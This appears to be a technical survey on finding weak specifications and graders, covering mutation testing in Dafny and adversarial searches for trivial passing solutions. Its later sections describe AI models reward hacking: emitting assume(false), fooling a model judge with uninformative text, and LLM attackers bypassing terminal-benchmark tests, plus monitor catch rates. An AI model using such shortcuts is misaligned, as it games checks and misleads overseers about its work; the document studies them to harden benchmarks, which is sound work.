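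| High | No postcondition constrains any of the output |
| Medium | The postconditions constrain only part of the output |
| Low | The postconditions depend on only part of the input |

The order-only sorting rule gets a high flag because it never mentions the input. The checker doesn't have to run Dafny's prover, which saves time on large systems. Verifying all of QBFT, the Ethereum protocol discussed earlier, can take about an hour each time.

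Goldweber and colleagues ran the checker on six open-source verified systems and, by following up on what it flagged, found five bugs in three specifications. All five bugs made the specifications too weak. The existing code appeared to be correct, so they confirmed the bugs by writing faulty versions of the code and showing that those also passed verification.

Only one of the five came from a high flag. It was in TrueSat, a verified program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The rules for constructing a formula did not mention the input, so a faulty version could ignore it.

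The other four came from medium flags: a second bug in TrueSat, one in a formal specification of Ethereum 2.0, and two in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services. A medium flag is a weaker hint, because the part of the output that the rules leave free may not matter, but each of the four took less than an hour to track down.

The Amazon bugs affected the library's main operations, encrypting and decrypting. Each returns an object with many fields, but the specification covered only some of them. The smaller routines underneath had their own specifications, but those guarantees did not carry over to the top level. A version of "encrypt" or "decrypt" that returned a single zero byte for every message would therefore have passed verification. The library is also the reference for versions in other languages, so anyone who relied on its specification to define correct behaviour would have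 found very little there. Goldweber and colleagues recommend specifying the expected value of every field.

The checker looks only at what the rules mention, so it can miss a rule that mentions everything but is still wrong. For example, it would not flag the items-only sorting rule, which refers to the whole input and the whole output but accepts an unsorted list. The same study found five more bugs only through other methods. One was in daisy-nfsd, a verified file server whose specification allowed a server to return an error for every request to write to a file or look up a file's attributes. Mutation testing provided the hint, but submitting a server that always returns an error would have exposed the same weakness. The developers already knew about it and agreed that it was subtle.

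### Agents that do nothing

Test suites for AI agents have the same weakness. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined τ-bench, which tests whether an agent can handle customers' requests to an airline or a shop. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it. The agent should look up the ticket, see that the change is forbidden, and refuse. The grader checks whether the booking system is unchanged at the end.

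An agent passes an impossible task if it leaves the booking system unchanged, so an agent that returns empty responses passes all of them. These tasks make up 38% of the airline section and 6% of the retail section. An agent built on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, scored only 35% on the airline section, so it must have failed some tasks that an agent that does nothing passes.

A correct refusal does leave everything unchanged, so the rule isn't wrong. But an idle agent also leaves everything unchanged, so no check on the final state can tell the two apart. Without the idle agent's score for comparison, a reader might take 35% as evidence that the GPT-4o agent understood the airline's rules in about a third of cases.

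An agent that prints the entire database can pass a few more tasks. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the grader checks whether a passage from the database appears anywhere in the agent's reply. Together with the impossible tasks, this lets an agent score 40% on the airline tasks without understanding anything.

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers how developers design tasks, grade them and report results. One item is to publish the scores of trivial agents beside those of real agents. Of the ten benchmarks the team assessed in detail, SWE-Lancer, which uses freelance programming jobs, and BIRD, which tests database queries, did not meet that item.

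A constant reply can score well when a language model does the grading. Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that a fixed reply, sent regardless of the question, scored highly with a model judge. They had designed the reply to exploit the judge's instructions, though, so it was closer to an attack than to the plain constants in the table. A year later, Zhu and colleagues reported a case that required no design. In WebArena, a benchmark for using websites, some tasks have "N/A" as the expected answer, and the model judge accepts an empty reply to them as correct. A specifier who plans to use a model judge should therefore try the empty reply and a few ordinary constants, such as "I don't know", before anything more elaborate.

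### Repairing programs by deleting code

The clearest evidence for running trivial candidates early comes from research on automatic program repair. Several systems of the early 2010s tried many small changes to a faulty program and accepted any that passed its test suite. Their developers reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 defects, a later system, AE, fixed 54 of the same 105, and RSRepair fixed all 24 it attempted.

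In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches, first checking whether the patched programs gave the right outputs on the inputs in the test suites. For 37 of GenProg's 55 defects, none of the patched programs did. Some of the tests had checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which conventionally signals success, so a program could pass them by quitting immediately with that code, without doing anything.

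They then examined the patches that did give the right outputs on the test inputs, and found that very few fixed the defect. Most were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a line or making a function return early. They removed the faulty behaviour along with the feature containing it, and the tests rarely exercised that feature in any other way. Some deletions removed security checks and introduced new vulnerabilities.

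To see how far deletion alone could go, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes a line or a block, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or inserts an early return. Kali did at least as well as the three repair systems:

| System | Defects with a patch that passes the tests | Defects with a correct patch | Passing patches equivalent to one deletion |
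|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair (24 defects attempted) | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | 27 | 3 | All, by design |

For 24 of Kali's 27 defects, then, the tests accepted a patch although Kali had found no correct one. If the earlier researchers had run a tool like Kali first, they would have known how much of their success deletion could account for. (*DafnyCert* applies a related idea to formal specifications, with a mutation that replaces a program's whole body.)

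Qi and colleagues also added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again on those defects. This time it produced no patches, correct or incorrect. Correct patches may have been outside the range of changes GenProg could make, or its search may have been too inefficient to find them.

People reading the patches may not have noticed the problem. An earlier study found that developers could maintain code containing some of GenProg's patches as accurately as code with human-written patches, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that this is less surprising if most of the patches only delete something, and that the study does not indicate whether any developer thought the patches were wrong.

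Deletion also has a legitimate use in diagnosing defects. Kali's patches often pointed to the exact lines that needed to change and almost always gave some insight into the cause. But trying deletion requires a working program, or most of one, so it suits repairs and upgrades better than tasks that start from nothing.

### Using a model to look for trivial programs

A fixed list leaves out any trivial solution that nobody thought of. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) instead used a language model to search for trivial programs. The system used Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, to translate programs from Dafny into Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Few Verus programs existed for a model to learn from, so the system gave the model its own successful translations as examples for the next round.

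This arrangement made weak specifications especially harmful. The model wrote both the specification and the program, so a translation with an almost empty specification would verify easily, and the model would then imitate it. Aggarwal and colleagues used three filters to keep such translations out:

- A text search rejected translations that used Verus features known to make any program pass, or that had trivial preconditions.
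- A language model compared each translation with the original program and rejected those that differed in intent or structure.
- An "exploit model" received only the specification and wrote 32 simple programs for it, such as one that always returns an empty array. If one of these verified, the system discarded the translation.

The exploit model found omissions that are easy to overlook, such as an array specification without a condition on the array's length. Its successful exploits became examples for its next round. By the end, the system had translated 247 of 562 programs and collected 579 exploits, each consisting of a specification and an unwanted program that satisfied it.

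Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the system on 100 programs without the filters. It appeared to translate a large share of them, mainly because it had learned to write `assume(false)`, a statement programmers use while debugging a proof. The statement makes the checker accept a falsehood, from which anything follows, just as anything verifies under an impossible precondition. It first appeared in a single program, but that program then became an example, and soon the model was using the statement in every program.

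Banning the statement did not solve the problem, because the system switched to trivial specifications and to a rarely used debugging feature that permits infinite loops. A program that never finishes can't return a wrong answer. This experiment removed all three filters together, so it doesn't show how much the exploit model contributed. The text search could have caught `assume(false)` without that model.

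Discarding every specification that a simple program can satisfy also discards some good ones, because some tasks have simple solutions. For example, a correct specification for returning the larger of two numbers should accept a one-line program. Aggarwal and colleagues could accept the loss because they had hundreds of programs to translate. Someone with only one specification has to check whether the program that passed does the job.

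Even a model that generates its own candidates will miss a degenerate solution that performs most of the required computation. The faulty FrodoKEM routine was nearly complete, and it passed test vectors that an empty output, a constant or a copy of the input would have failed.

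## Mutation testing: changing a good solution or the rules and seeing what still passes

A list of trivial candidates can't show whether a specification would catch work that is almost right. Mutation testing can, at least for some kinds of mistake. Programmers have run mutants, copies of a program with one small change, against their test suites since the 1970s, and the same steps work for a formal specification:

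1. Take a solution that satisfies the specification.
2. Choose some mutation operators. Each operator is a recipe for one kind of change, such as replacing < with <= or deleting a statement.
3. Apply each operator everywhere it fits, making a separate mutant each time.
4. Run the grader on every mutant.
5. Find out why each survivor passed. Either it is equivalent to the original, or it behaves differently and the specification allows the difference.

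When testers calculate the mutation score, they usually leave out mutants that don't compile. They should leave out equivalent mutants too, but they have to identify those first.

### Five mutants of a sorting program

The program below sorts a list by moving each number to the left until the number before it is no larger.

```
a := copy of input
for i from 1 to length(a) - 1:
    j := i
    while j > 0 and a[j-1] > a[j]:
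        swap a[j-1] and a[j]
        j := j - 1
return a
```

The table shows five mutants of it, with their outputs for two inputs and the verdicts of the order-only and full sorting specifications.

| Mutant | Change | [1, 6, 7, 2] gives | [5, 3, 3] gives | Order-only | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed comparison | `a[j-1] > a[j]` becomes `a[j-1] < a[j]` | [7, 6, 2, 1] | [5, 3, 3] | reject | reject |
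| Last item skipped | The loop stops one item early | [1, 6, 7, 2] | [3, 5, 3] | reject | reject |
| Duplicates dropped | Returns `a` without repeats | [1, 2, 6, 7] | [3, 5] | **accept** | reject |
| Empty output | Returns [] | [] | [] | **accept** | reject |
| Equivalent change | `a[j-1] > a[j]` becomes `a[j-1] >= a[j]` | [1, 2, 6, 7] | [3, 3, 5] | accept | accept |

The order-only specification rejects 2 of the 5 mutants, or 2 of 4 once the tester excludes the equivalent one. The full specification rejects all 4. Counting the equivalent mutant would lower the full specification's score to 80%, although nothing is wrong with that specification.

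One of the two unwanted survivors drops repeated items and the other drops everything, so the missing rule must concern which items the output contains.

Whether a mutant is equivalent can depend on the task. Swapping two equal numbers makes no difference, but if the program sorted payslips by date, the `>=` version would reverse the order of payslips with the same date. No program can recognise every equivalent mutant, so a person often has to decide.

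### Examining the survivors

In *How Verified (or Tested) is My Code?*, Groce, Ahmed and colleagues followed these steps with a quicksort program written in C. They wrote a check that the output was in ascending order and ran it with CBMC, a tool that tries every possible array up to a chosen size. The program passed. They then generated 81 mutants, six of which didn't compile.

| Largest array | Surviving mutants | Time for this round |
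|---|---|---|
| 1 item | 71 | Under 1.5 minutes |
| 2 items | 26 | About 13 minutes |
| 3 items | 8 | About 33 minutes |
| 4 items | 7 | Nearly 9 hours |

Most mutants survived the first round because it tested only lists of one item, which are always in order. The rules were the same in every round, so a poor score can also mean the test inputs are too small.

Groce and colleagues examined the eight mutants that survived with three items. Two replaced the constant in an endless loop with another that has the same effect. A tool could have removed these automatically, because they compile to the same machine code as the original. Five changed a comparison in a way that matters in only one corner case.

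The last mutant was missing one line from the code that swaps two items, so one item overwrote the other. To see why it still passed, they had CBMC produce a run that executed the mutated code and passed the check. The input [2147414872, 2147480408, −1073743560] produced the output [2147414872, 2147480408, 2147480408], which was in order but had lost the negative number. Like the order-only specification, the check didn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

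They fixed it by picking a value and requiring that value to appear equally often in the input and the output. CBMC checks every possible value, so this amounts to comparing multisets.

The mutant made the search more informative. Groce and colleagues note that a tester could instead replace the sorting program with one that returns arbitrary numbers and ask for any run that passes, but CBMC might then set every number to zero, which would reveal very little.

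### Mutating the rules

IronSpec instead keeps the program fixed and mutates the specification, looking for a stricter version that the program still satisfies. If it finds one, the program does something that the original specification doesn't require.

Suppose a sorting specification requires ascending order and an output no longer than the input. One mutant requires an output exactly as long as the input. A correct sorting program satisfies this too, so the mutant survives. The tester then looks at the outputs that the original accepts and the mutant rejects, which are all the ascending lists shorter than the input, including the empty list.

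IronSpec puts each mutant through three checks:

- It tries to prove that the mutated rules accept everything the original rules accept. If so, they are no stricter, and the program was bound to pass.
- It discards mutants that make the specification vacuous.
- It runs the full proof of the program again with the mutated rules.

A mutant survives if it passes all three checks. When one survivor is stricter than another, the tester only needs to look at the stricter one. For preconditions, IronSpec looks for looser versions instead, since these can show that the original excludes inputs the program could handle.

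Goldweber and colleagues give two reasons for mutating the rules rather than the program. Specifications are shorter than programs, so there are fewer mutants to check. Dafny can also often prove that one rule is no stricter than another, which lets IronSpec discard uninformative mutants automatically. There is no similar way to compare programs in general, so mutating them would leave a person with more false alarms to review.

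Ji and Xu mutate the program instead. They expect a tool that mutates programs to work on more systems, because most programs use the same basic operators while specifications come in many forms. In one of their examples, a program adds 1 to every number in a list. The specification checks each number in the result but not the length of the list, so a mutant that also deletes the last number passes.

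Mutating the rules is unlikely to reveal a missing rule, because a small change to an existing rule rarely produces the missing one. In one of IronSpec's tests, a faulty one-line specification for sorting was paired with a correct program, and none of its 50 mutants survived. Goldweber and colleagues attribute this to extra conditions in the program's proof. For the order-only rule, though, one would expect no survivors anyway. A correct sorting program can return any ascending list, so it would break any stricter rule that mentions only the output. A survivor would have to mention the input, and changing one operator doesn't turn "ascending order" into "the same items". Mutating the program exposes this fault easily, as the table of five mutants shows.

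### What IronSpec's survivors revealed

Across all the specifications that Goldweber and colleagues tested, 61 mutants survived, and they judged 13 of these to be false alarms. By their published counts, 36 of the survivors came from small specifications with known faults, and 25 came from three real systems. All 13 false alarms were among those 25, so the overall figures make the method look more precise than it was on real systems.

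Eleven of the false alarms concerned the attacker model in QBFT, the Ethereum protocol. A stricter rule there makes the attacker weaker, and a system that is safe against one attacker is also safe against a weaker one, so the proof should still pass. But some of the surviving mutants allowed no attackers at all, or only trivial moves. This made Goldweber and colleagues wonder whether the original model was already too restrictive, which led them to the errors described earlier.

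Of the 12 survivors that were not false alarms, three referred to part of QBFT's network state that nothing else in the specification mentioned, so they revealed an unnecessary detail rather than a bug. Six came from a protocol that lets a group of computers share the duties of one Ethereum validator. Some of these six pointed to loose rules about the statements an attacker could create, and Goldweber and colleagues constructed a case in which those rules could allow a safety violation.

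The last three came from daisy-nfsd and pointed to the weakness described earlier, which let the file server return an error for every request. The mutants took minutes to run, and the whole investigation took one to two hours, including time to understand the system.

Mutation testing gave the first hint of two of the ten bugs that IronSpec's methods found in real systems. Unlike the syntax checks and hand-written proofs, it needs a program with a complete proof.

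### How MutDafny counts survivors

In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) mutated Dafny programs on a much larger scale. Their tool has 40 mutation operators, 30 of them taken from tools for other languages. For the other ten, they searched public Dafny projects and read 1,475 changes whose descriptions suggested a bug fix. Reversing a fix recreates a mistake that someone made, such as passing two arguments in the wrong order or using the wrong variable.

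They ran the tool on 794 programs:

| Outcome | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Rejected | 76,517 |
| Survived | 30,459 |
| Invalid | 10,996 |
| Timed out | 486 |
| Total | 118,458 |

The programs' mutation scores averaged 82%, with a program with five mutants counting as much as one with five hundred. When the mutants from all programs are pooled, the specifications rejected about 72% (76,517 of the 106,976 that either failed or survived). Both figures exclude invalid and timed-out mutants and count equivalent ones as survivors.

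Nearly two thirds of the survivors were in parts of programs that had no postcondition of their own. This can be harmless, since the rules for a larger routine may cover the smaller routines it uses. Amaral and colleagues therefore concentrated on code with postconditions and checked all 284 such survivors in 24 randomly chosen files:

- 157 were equivalent to the original program.
- 77 revealed a real weakness.
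- 50 were unclear.

The work took one person eight hours. The 77 useful survivors came from only five weak specifications, with 2 to 27 from each. The number of survivors doesn't measure how serious a weakness is. The specification with only two survivors was for finding the elements that two arrays share, and it accepted an empty list for any input, the same omission Lahiri found. One with 25 survivors was for adding a value to a search tree. It required the result to be a valid tree but didn't require it to contain the new value, so a program could leave the tree unchanged.

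The most productive operators replaced an expression with a fixed value or one variable with another, and between 20% and 25% of their mutants survived. The operators that left the highest share of survivors were less useful. One that rearranged the branches of a program left 364 survivors from 369 mutants, but none of the 77 useful ones came from it.

### A second program that gives a different answer

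*DafnyCert* automates much of the work of separating equivalent mutants from useful ones. It first tries to prove that the specification allows only one output for each input. If that fails, it looks for a certificate of weakness, which has two parts:

- a second program that Dafny can prove correct under the same, unchanged specification;
- a valid input for which the two programs return different outputs.

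To find one, the tool generates up to 200 inputs that meet the precondition and runs the original program on them. It then makes mutants, keeps those that verify, and runs them on the same inputs. Any difference in the outputs proves that the mutant isn't equivalent. The certificate goes into a single file that anyone can check with Dafny without trusting the tool.

One of the specifications is for adding rungs to a ladder. The program receives the heights of the existing rungs and the longest step a person can take, and should return the smallest number of extra rungs needed to reach the top. The specification only requires the answer to be at least zero. *DafnyCert*'s mutant replaces the whole program with one that always returns 0, and both versions verify. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the mutant returns 0.

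Mutation testing is useful to a weak specifier because the starting program only has to pass the specification, even if it is incorrect. If a task has just one right answer and two passing programs give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. The starting program can therefore come from a language model. IronSpec's results are consistent with this, since mutating the rules produced useful hints even when the program was wrong.

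The researchers applied the technique to 3,910 methods (individual routines) from two collections of Dafny programs. Of these, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications, and the tool certified 3,055 of those automatically. All the methods came from benchmark problems rather than industrial software, so 85% isn't an estimate for specifications in general.

Both collections already labelled some specifications as strong, and many of these labels were wrong. In VeriEquivBench, a language model had produced both the specifications and their labels, and 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (70%) were weak. This count covers only files with one method, because the labels apply to whole files. In Dafny-Synthesis, people had assigned the labels, and the published counts imply that 19 of the 185 specifications labelled strong (10%) were weak. Some tasks may have several right answers, so these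 percentages may slightly overstate the errors.

VeriEquivBench also labelled some strong specifications as weak. Among the single-method files, 88 specifications labelled weak allowed only one output. Two of the researchers compared ten of these with the task descriptions, and all ten matched. For five of the ten, the supposedly strong version of the same specification had no postcondition. The labels recorded which step of the process had produced each specification, and nobody had assessed the result.

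### What the mutation score means

A mutation score is only an indication, unlike a certificate of weakness, which is proof. Two specifications with opposite faults can have the same score. The items-only sorting specification accepts the first two mutants in the table and rejects the next two, so it scores 2 out of 4, the same as the order-only specification.

Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, compared mutation scores with human judgements of completeness. Their benchmark, FormalBench, tests how well language models write specifications for 700 Java programs and uses a mutation score to measure how much of a program's behaviour a specification covers. Annotators examined 20 of the generated specifications and labelled 8 complete and 12 incomplete. The complete ones scored 0.91 on average, with a spread of 0.08, and the incomplete ones scored 0.77,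 with a spread of 0.19.

The annotators also compared the incomplete specifications in pairs and picked the more complete one from each pair. Cohen's kappa between the score and the annotators was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This supports using the score to rank specifications, but 20 is a small sample. The two groups' scores also overlap, so a specification that scores 0.9 could belong to either.

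*Spec-Harness* shows how misleading the numbers can be. One of its examples is a short Java program that turns capital letters into small ones and small letters into capitals, and leaves other characters alone. The researchers made 33 mutants of it and scored three specifications:

| Specification | Mutation score |
|---|---|
| Requires nothing | 0.09 |
| Requires small letters to become some capital letter | 0.36 |
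| States the exact result in every case | 0.94 |

A specification that requires nothing should score zero, but it scores 0.09 because the proof checker also looks for arithmetic problems in the code. For a few mutants, the checker couldn't prove that a number stayed in range, and FormalBench's method counts every failed proof as a rejection. FormalBench also counts timeouts as rejections, whereas MutDafny excludes them, so their scores aren't comparable. The exact specification scores below 1 because two of the mutants are equivalent to the original solution, so someone trying to improve it couldn't tell from the score that there was nothing left to fix.

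The specification that scores 0.36 has two faults. Its postcondition is too weak, because it allows "a" to become "Q", and its precondition is too strong, because it excludes characters such as "+" that the program handles correctly. Readers can't tell from the score which part is at fault. Correcting the precondition raises the score only to 0.39, and even that gain comes from another failed range check.

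In the *Spec-Harness* study, 22.7% of the 14,936 machine-written specifications that passed verification had no postcondition, so they required nothing of the program's result.

The score also doesn't measure false rejections. It makes sense only if the original program passes, since a specification that rejects everything also rejects every mutant. In FormalBench's results, the model CodeLlama-34B has a perfect mutation score, but only 0.1% of its specifications passed verification, or about one program in 700.

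*DafnyCert* provides a larger test. For 324 methods, the tool couldn't find a certificate and relied on the mutation score alone. It classified a specification as strong if the specification rejected every mutant, and as weak otherwise. Later certificates showed that 72 of the specifications were strong, but 61 of these had at least one surviving mutant, presumably an equivalent one. Another 21 specifications rejected every mutant but were weak. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classification scored 0.10. Lowering the cut-off to a mutation score of 83% would have raised this to 0.70, but the researchers could find that cut-off only by using the correct classifications.

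These cases were the hardest for the tool, so the score would probably do better on ordinary ones. Still, a specifier learns more from reading the surviving mutants than from the score. The score is most useful for comparing two versions of a specification on the same mutants, with equivalent ones removed.

### Small errors and large ones

Mutation testing tries small changes, so a good score is reassuring about larger faults only if two assumptions hold, both set out by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward in 1978. The "competent programmer hypothesis" is that people write programs that are close to correct, so most of their errors are small. The "coupling effect" is that tests sensitive enough to catch small errors will also catch most large ones.

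Reasonable evidence supports both in ordinary programming. In 2014, Just and colleagues examined 357 real faults in five Java programs. For 73% of them, the tests that exposed the fault also caught mutants that earlier tests had missed. The other 27% had no such link to common mutation operators.

MutDafny's results suggest that realistic errors are somewhat harder to catch. Excluding invalid and timed-out mutants, specifications rejected about 67% of the mutants from the ten operators based on real bug fixes and 73% of those from the other 30. Some of this gap may exist because the two groups contain different shares of equivalent mutants.

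Neither assumption guarantees anything about a particular specification. Suppose a sorting specification requires the output to be in ascending order and to have the same length and total as the input. It rejects all four non-equivalent mutants in the table, so it has a perfect score. It would usually catch the faulty swap in the quicksort program too, because overwriting one number with a different one changes the total. But it accepts [4, 4, 4, 4] for the input [1, 6, 7, 2], since both lists add up to 16. A program that divides the total as evenly as possible among the right number of entries would pass on every input without sorting anything.

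A person trying to sort a list would be unlikely to write that program by accident, but a solver that optimises for passing could easily arrive at it, because it keeps whatever the grader accepts, however far that is from a correct solution. This breaks the first assumption. It also weakens the case for the second, because the averaging program isn't a sorting program with several small errors. The model that learned to write `assume(false)` in the AlphaVerus experiment had likewise found a way to pass that was unrelated to the task.

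On benchmark problems, large changes can expose weak specifications with few mutants. In a sample of 491 methods, *DafnyCert*'s full set of mutation operators found a certificate of weakness for 404. One operator, which replaces the whole program with default outputs such as 0 or an empty list, would have been enough for 73% of the 404 and produced only 0.6% of the mutants. MutDafny's original operators, most of which make small changes, together covered 97.5% but needed far more mutants. The coupling effect therefore held well for these specifications, although many of them were so weak that almost any change would have exposed them.

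Ji and Xu report that random mutation is less effective at finding "deeper" gaps in complicated programs. Their tool instead evolves mutants by counting the verification errors each one causes and giving those with fewer errors more chances to mutate further. This makes it a simple optimiser for passing verification. The changes accumulate over many rounds, so a mutant that passes can be very different from the original program.

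A language model can go further than mutation because it can write any program. *DafnyCert*'s automatic search failed on 268 weak specifications. The researchers completed a few certificates by hand and gave the other cases to a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 5, which produced a valid certificate for every one. Mutation didn't cause all of the original failures, since in 107 cases the tool hadn't found any valid inputs. But in 96 cases it had at least 50 valid inputs and some surviving mutants, and every surviving mutant gave the same answers as the original program on the inputs the tool tried.

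## Setting an adversary to pass without doing the task

Unlike a mutation tool, which changes a solution that already passes, an attacker starts from the specification and searches for anything that passes, whether or not it resembles a solution. The coding agent that completed *DafnyCert*'s missing certificates worked much like an attacker, although it had to write a program whose answers differed from those of an existing one.

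This search needs no passing program to mutate, so a weak specifier can run it before anyone has done the task. The specification can also be a written rubric. However, a failed search is harder to interpret than the results of mutation testing. When an attacker gives up, the tester learns only that this attacker found nothing, whereas applying 40 mutation operators would show which changes the specification rejects.

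### Four search tools on one weak rule

The earlier sorting rule requires the output to be in ascending order and have the same length and total as the input. For [1, 6, 7, 2], whose total is 16, exactly 64 lists of non-negative whole numbers satisfy the rule, and 63 of them are wrong.

A constraint solver takes formulas with unknown values and tries either to find values that make them all true or to prove that none exist. The tester can't ask it for a wrong output, because nobody has a formula for W(x), the outputs that the specifier wants, but can ask for two different outputs for the same input. With a precondition P and a postcondition Q, the query is:

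find x, y₁ and y₂ such that P(x), Q(x, y₁), Q(x, y₂) and y₁ ≠ y₂.

This is *DafnyCert*'s definition of a weak specification, except that the outputs needn't come from programs. For the sorting rule, the solver might return [1, 2, 6, 7] and [4, 4, 4, 4]. A model finder such as Alloy runs the same kind of query over every case up to a size the tester chooses, so it can miss a weakness that appears only in longer lists. If either tool returns a dull case full of zeros, as CBMC might have done with the quicksort program, the tester can add a condition that excludes it and run the query again.

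Random generation needs only the grader, because the tester produces outputs at random and keeps those that pass. With four whole numbers between 0 and 16, 64 of the 83,521 possible lists pass, or about one in 1,300, so a computer would find a wrong list that passes almost at once. With numbers between 0 and 100, the rate falls to about one in 1.6 million. If the output is a program or a report, nearly all random text fails for uninteresting reasons.

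An optimiser needs a score that shows partial progress, such as how far the total is from 16. Starting from [0, 0, 0, 0], it can add 1 to the last number whenever that improves the score. After sixteen steps it reaches [0, 0, 0, 16], which passes. Reinforcement learning applies the same idea to a model, which attempts the task many times. The grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

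A language model can read the rules and reason about what they leave out. Because the sorting rule doesn't mention the individual numbers, the model might write [0, 0, 0, 16] straight away.

| Tool | Suits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint solver or model finder | Formal rules about numbers, lists and other simple data | Can't apply a rubric in English or a test suite that runs a whole system |
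| Random generation | Short outputs and a fast grader | Finds only weaknesses that let a fair share of outputs through |
| Optimiser or reinforcement learning | Graders that give partial credit, and graders that will later train a model | Takes many runs, and makes no progress if no early attempt earns anything |
| Language model told to pass without doing the work | Rubrics, test suites, and tasks that involve files and programs | Depends on what the model knows, and varies from run to run |

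### A weakness that reinforcement learning found

Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta with 1,120 scenarios in which an AI agent uses simulated phone apps, such as email and a calendar. Its grader compares the agent's actions that change something, such as sending a message, with a reference sequence that a person wrote. Some details must match exactly, and a language model judges the rest, such as the wording of an email.

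In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) used this grader as the reward for reinforcement learning, and the model learned to exploit the grader's first version. In scenarios that ask the agent to look something up, the only action to grade is the final answer. The model learned to send increasingly complicated text that contained no useful information but led the judge to accept it. Adding a check on the answer's style, the same for every task, stopped this.

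Froger and colleagues also tested the grader by altering the reference actions. Some alterations kept the solution valid and others made it invalid, and the grader had to tell them apart. They warn that such tests catch only behaviour that somebody anticipated, and that the altered actions may not resemble anything a real agent does.

Froger and colleagues don't say whether they tested the grader with the altered actions before or after reinforcement learning broke it. *ARE* (2025), an earlier paper on the same software, doesn't give the order either, and shows only that a set of hand-labelled runs came after the altered actions. The hole is therefore evidence of what an optimiser can find, but not that the altered actions had missed it. They probably would have missed it, since few people would think of turning a correct answer into text like that.

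The hand-labelled runs have a similar limit. The grader agreed with the human labels on 98% of 450 such runs, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. But those runs came from agents attempting the scenarios, and a type of false acceptance that is rare in such runs can become common during training.

### Instructing a language model to attack

Two papers from 2026 describe language-model attackers in detail: Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, and Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. Both study terminal-agent benchmarks, in which an AI agent works at a computer's command line, perhaps to configure a server or train a model, and a test suite then checks the result. They also use KernelBench, where an agent writes fast programs for graphics processors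 and the grader measures how much faster they run than a reference program. In both papers a second model repairs the grader after a successful attack. (Work on AI agents usually calls such attacks "reward hacking".)

The attacker receives the ordinary task instructions plus a passage about its goal. For terminal tasks, Zeng and colleagues tell it that it is an authorised tester and that success means passing the task's checks by a shortcut. If it can't find one, it should stop and report that rather than complete the task normally. For KernelBench, they tell it that its score is the measured speed-up and that it should raise the score by any means. Because that wording also allows honest work, more of the passing solutions have to be sorted afterwards into honest ones and shortcuts.

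Models don't always follow an instruction to cheat. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, published the attack runs that both of the other papers rely on. They told three models to look for ways past the tests without solving the task as intended, and a language model judged the results:

| Attacker | Runs | Passed by an attack | Passed honestly | Failed | Attacks as a share of passes |
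|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,462 | 1,119 | 1,027 | 316 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,163 | 1,495 | 38 | 630 | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,664 | 1,018 | 151 | 495 | 87% |
| All | 6,289 | 3,632 | 1,216 | 1,441 | 75% |

The judge classified 75% of the 4,848 passing runs as attacks. Counting every pass as an attack would have nearly doubled Opus's total. The 75% comes from tasks where an earlier round had already found a way to cheat, so it doesn't predict how attackers would do on an untested benchmark.

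The number of attempts matters because one failure says little. Zhong and colleagues allow up to three attempts in each round and measure success in two ways:

- Per attempt: successful attacks ÷ all attempts
- Per task: tasks with at least one successful attack ÷ all tasks

When Gemini 3.1 Pro made three attempts on each of 77 terminal tasks, it succeeded in 39.2% of attempts and on 55.8% of tasks. If each attempt had the same independent 39.2% chance of success, three attempts would succeed on about 78% of tasks. The actual figure is lower because the attacker succeeded repeatedly on some tasks and rarely or never on others. More attempts on the latter may therefore achieve less than the per-attempt rate suggests, which readers can see only if a report gives both rates.

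Within a round, Zeng and colleagues also give the attacker a summary of each failed attempt and the grader's output, so that it doesn't repeat a failed approach. A tester who wants to measure a success rate should start each attempt afresh, because attempts aren't independent if the attacker learns from earlier ones. Zeng and colleagues do this in their final evaluations, where the attackers get no information about earlier rounds.

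### Separating attacks from honest solutions

An attacker may pass by solving the task honestly, as Opus's runs show, so Zeng and colleagues use a judge to distinguish honest solutions from attacks. The judge receives the task, the attacker's account of what it did and, when available, the end of the grader's output, which it should trust over the attacker's account. The judge can also record that the grader blocked a real attack, or that the attacker ran out of time. These outcomes are worth recording because they point to weaknesses that a better attempt might exploit. The attacker must also repeat its attack before reporting it.

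In the audit, the researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks with at least one reported attack and found no false alarms. The check did not cover attacks that the judge misclassified as honest work. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which uses the same data, reports that the attack runs include "non-serious" hacks as well as serious exploits, so a positive verdict from the judge can mean either.

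The tester should keep the attacker's reasoning as well as its actions. Bercovich and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to score runs for suspicion, using a threshold that flagged 5% of honest runs. It caught 82% of the attacks when it could see the reasoning, but 44% when it saw only the actions and their results. Some of that gap may come from circular labeling, since a language model that read the full records had decided which runs were attacks. Still, attacks that relied on an oversimplified method or a loophole in the wording became noticeably harder to detect without the explicit mentions of cheating.

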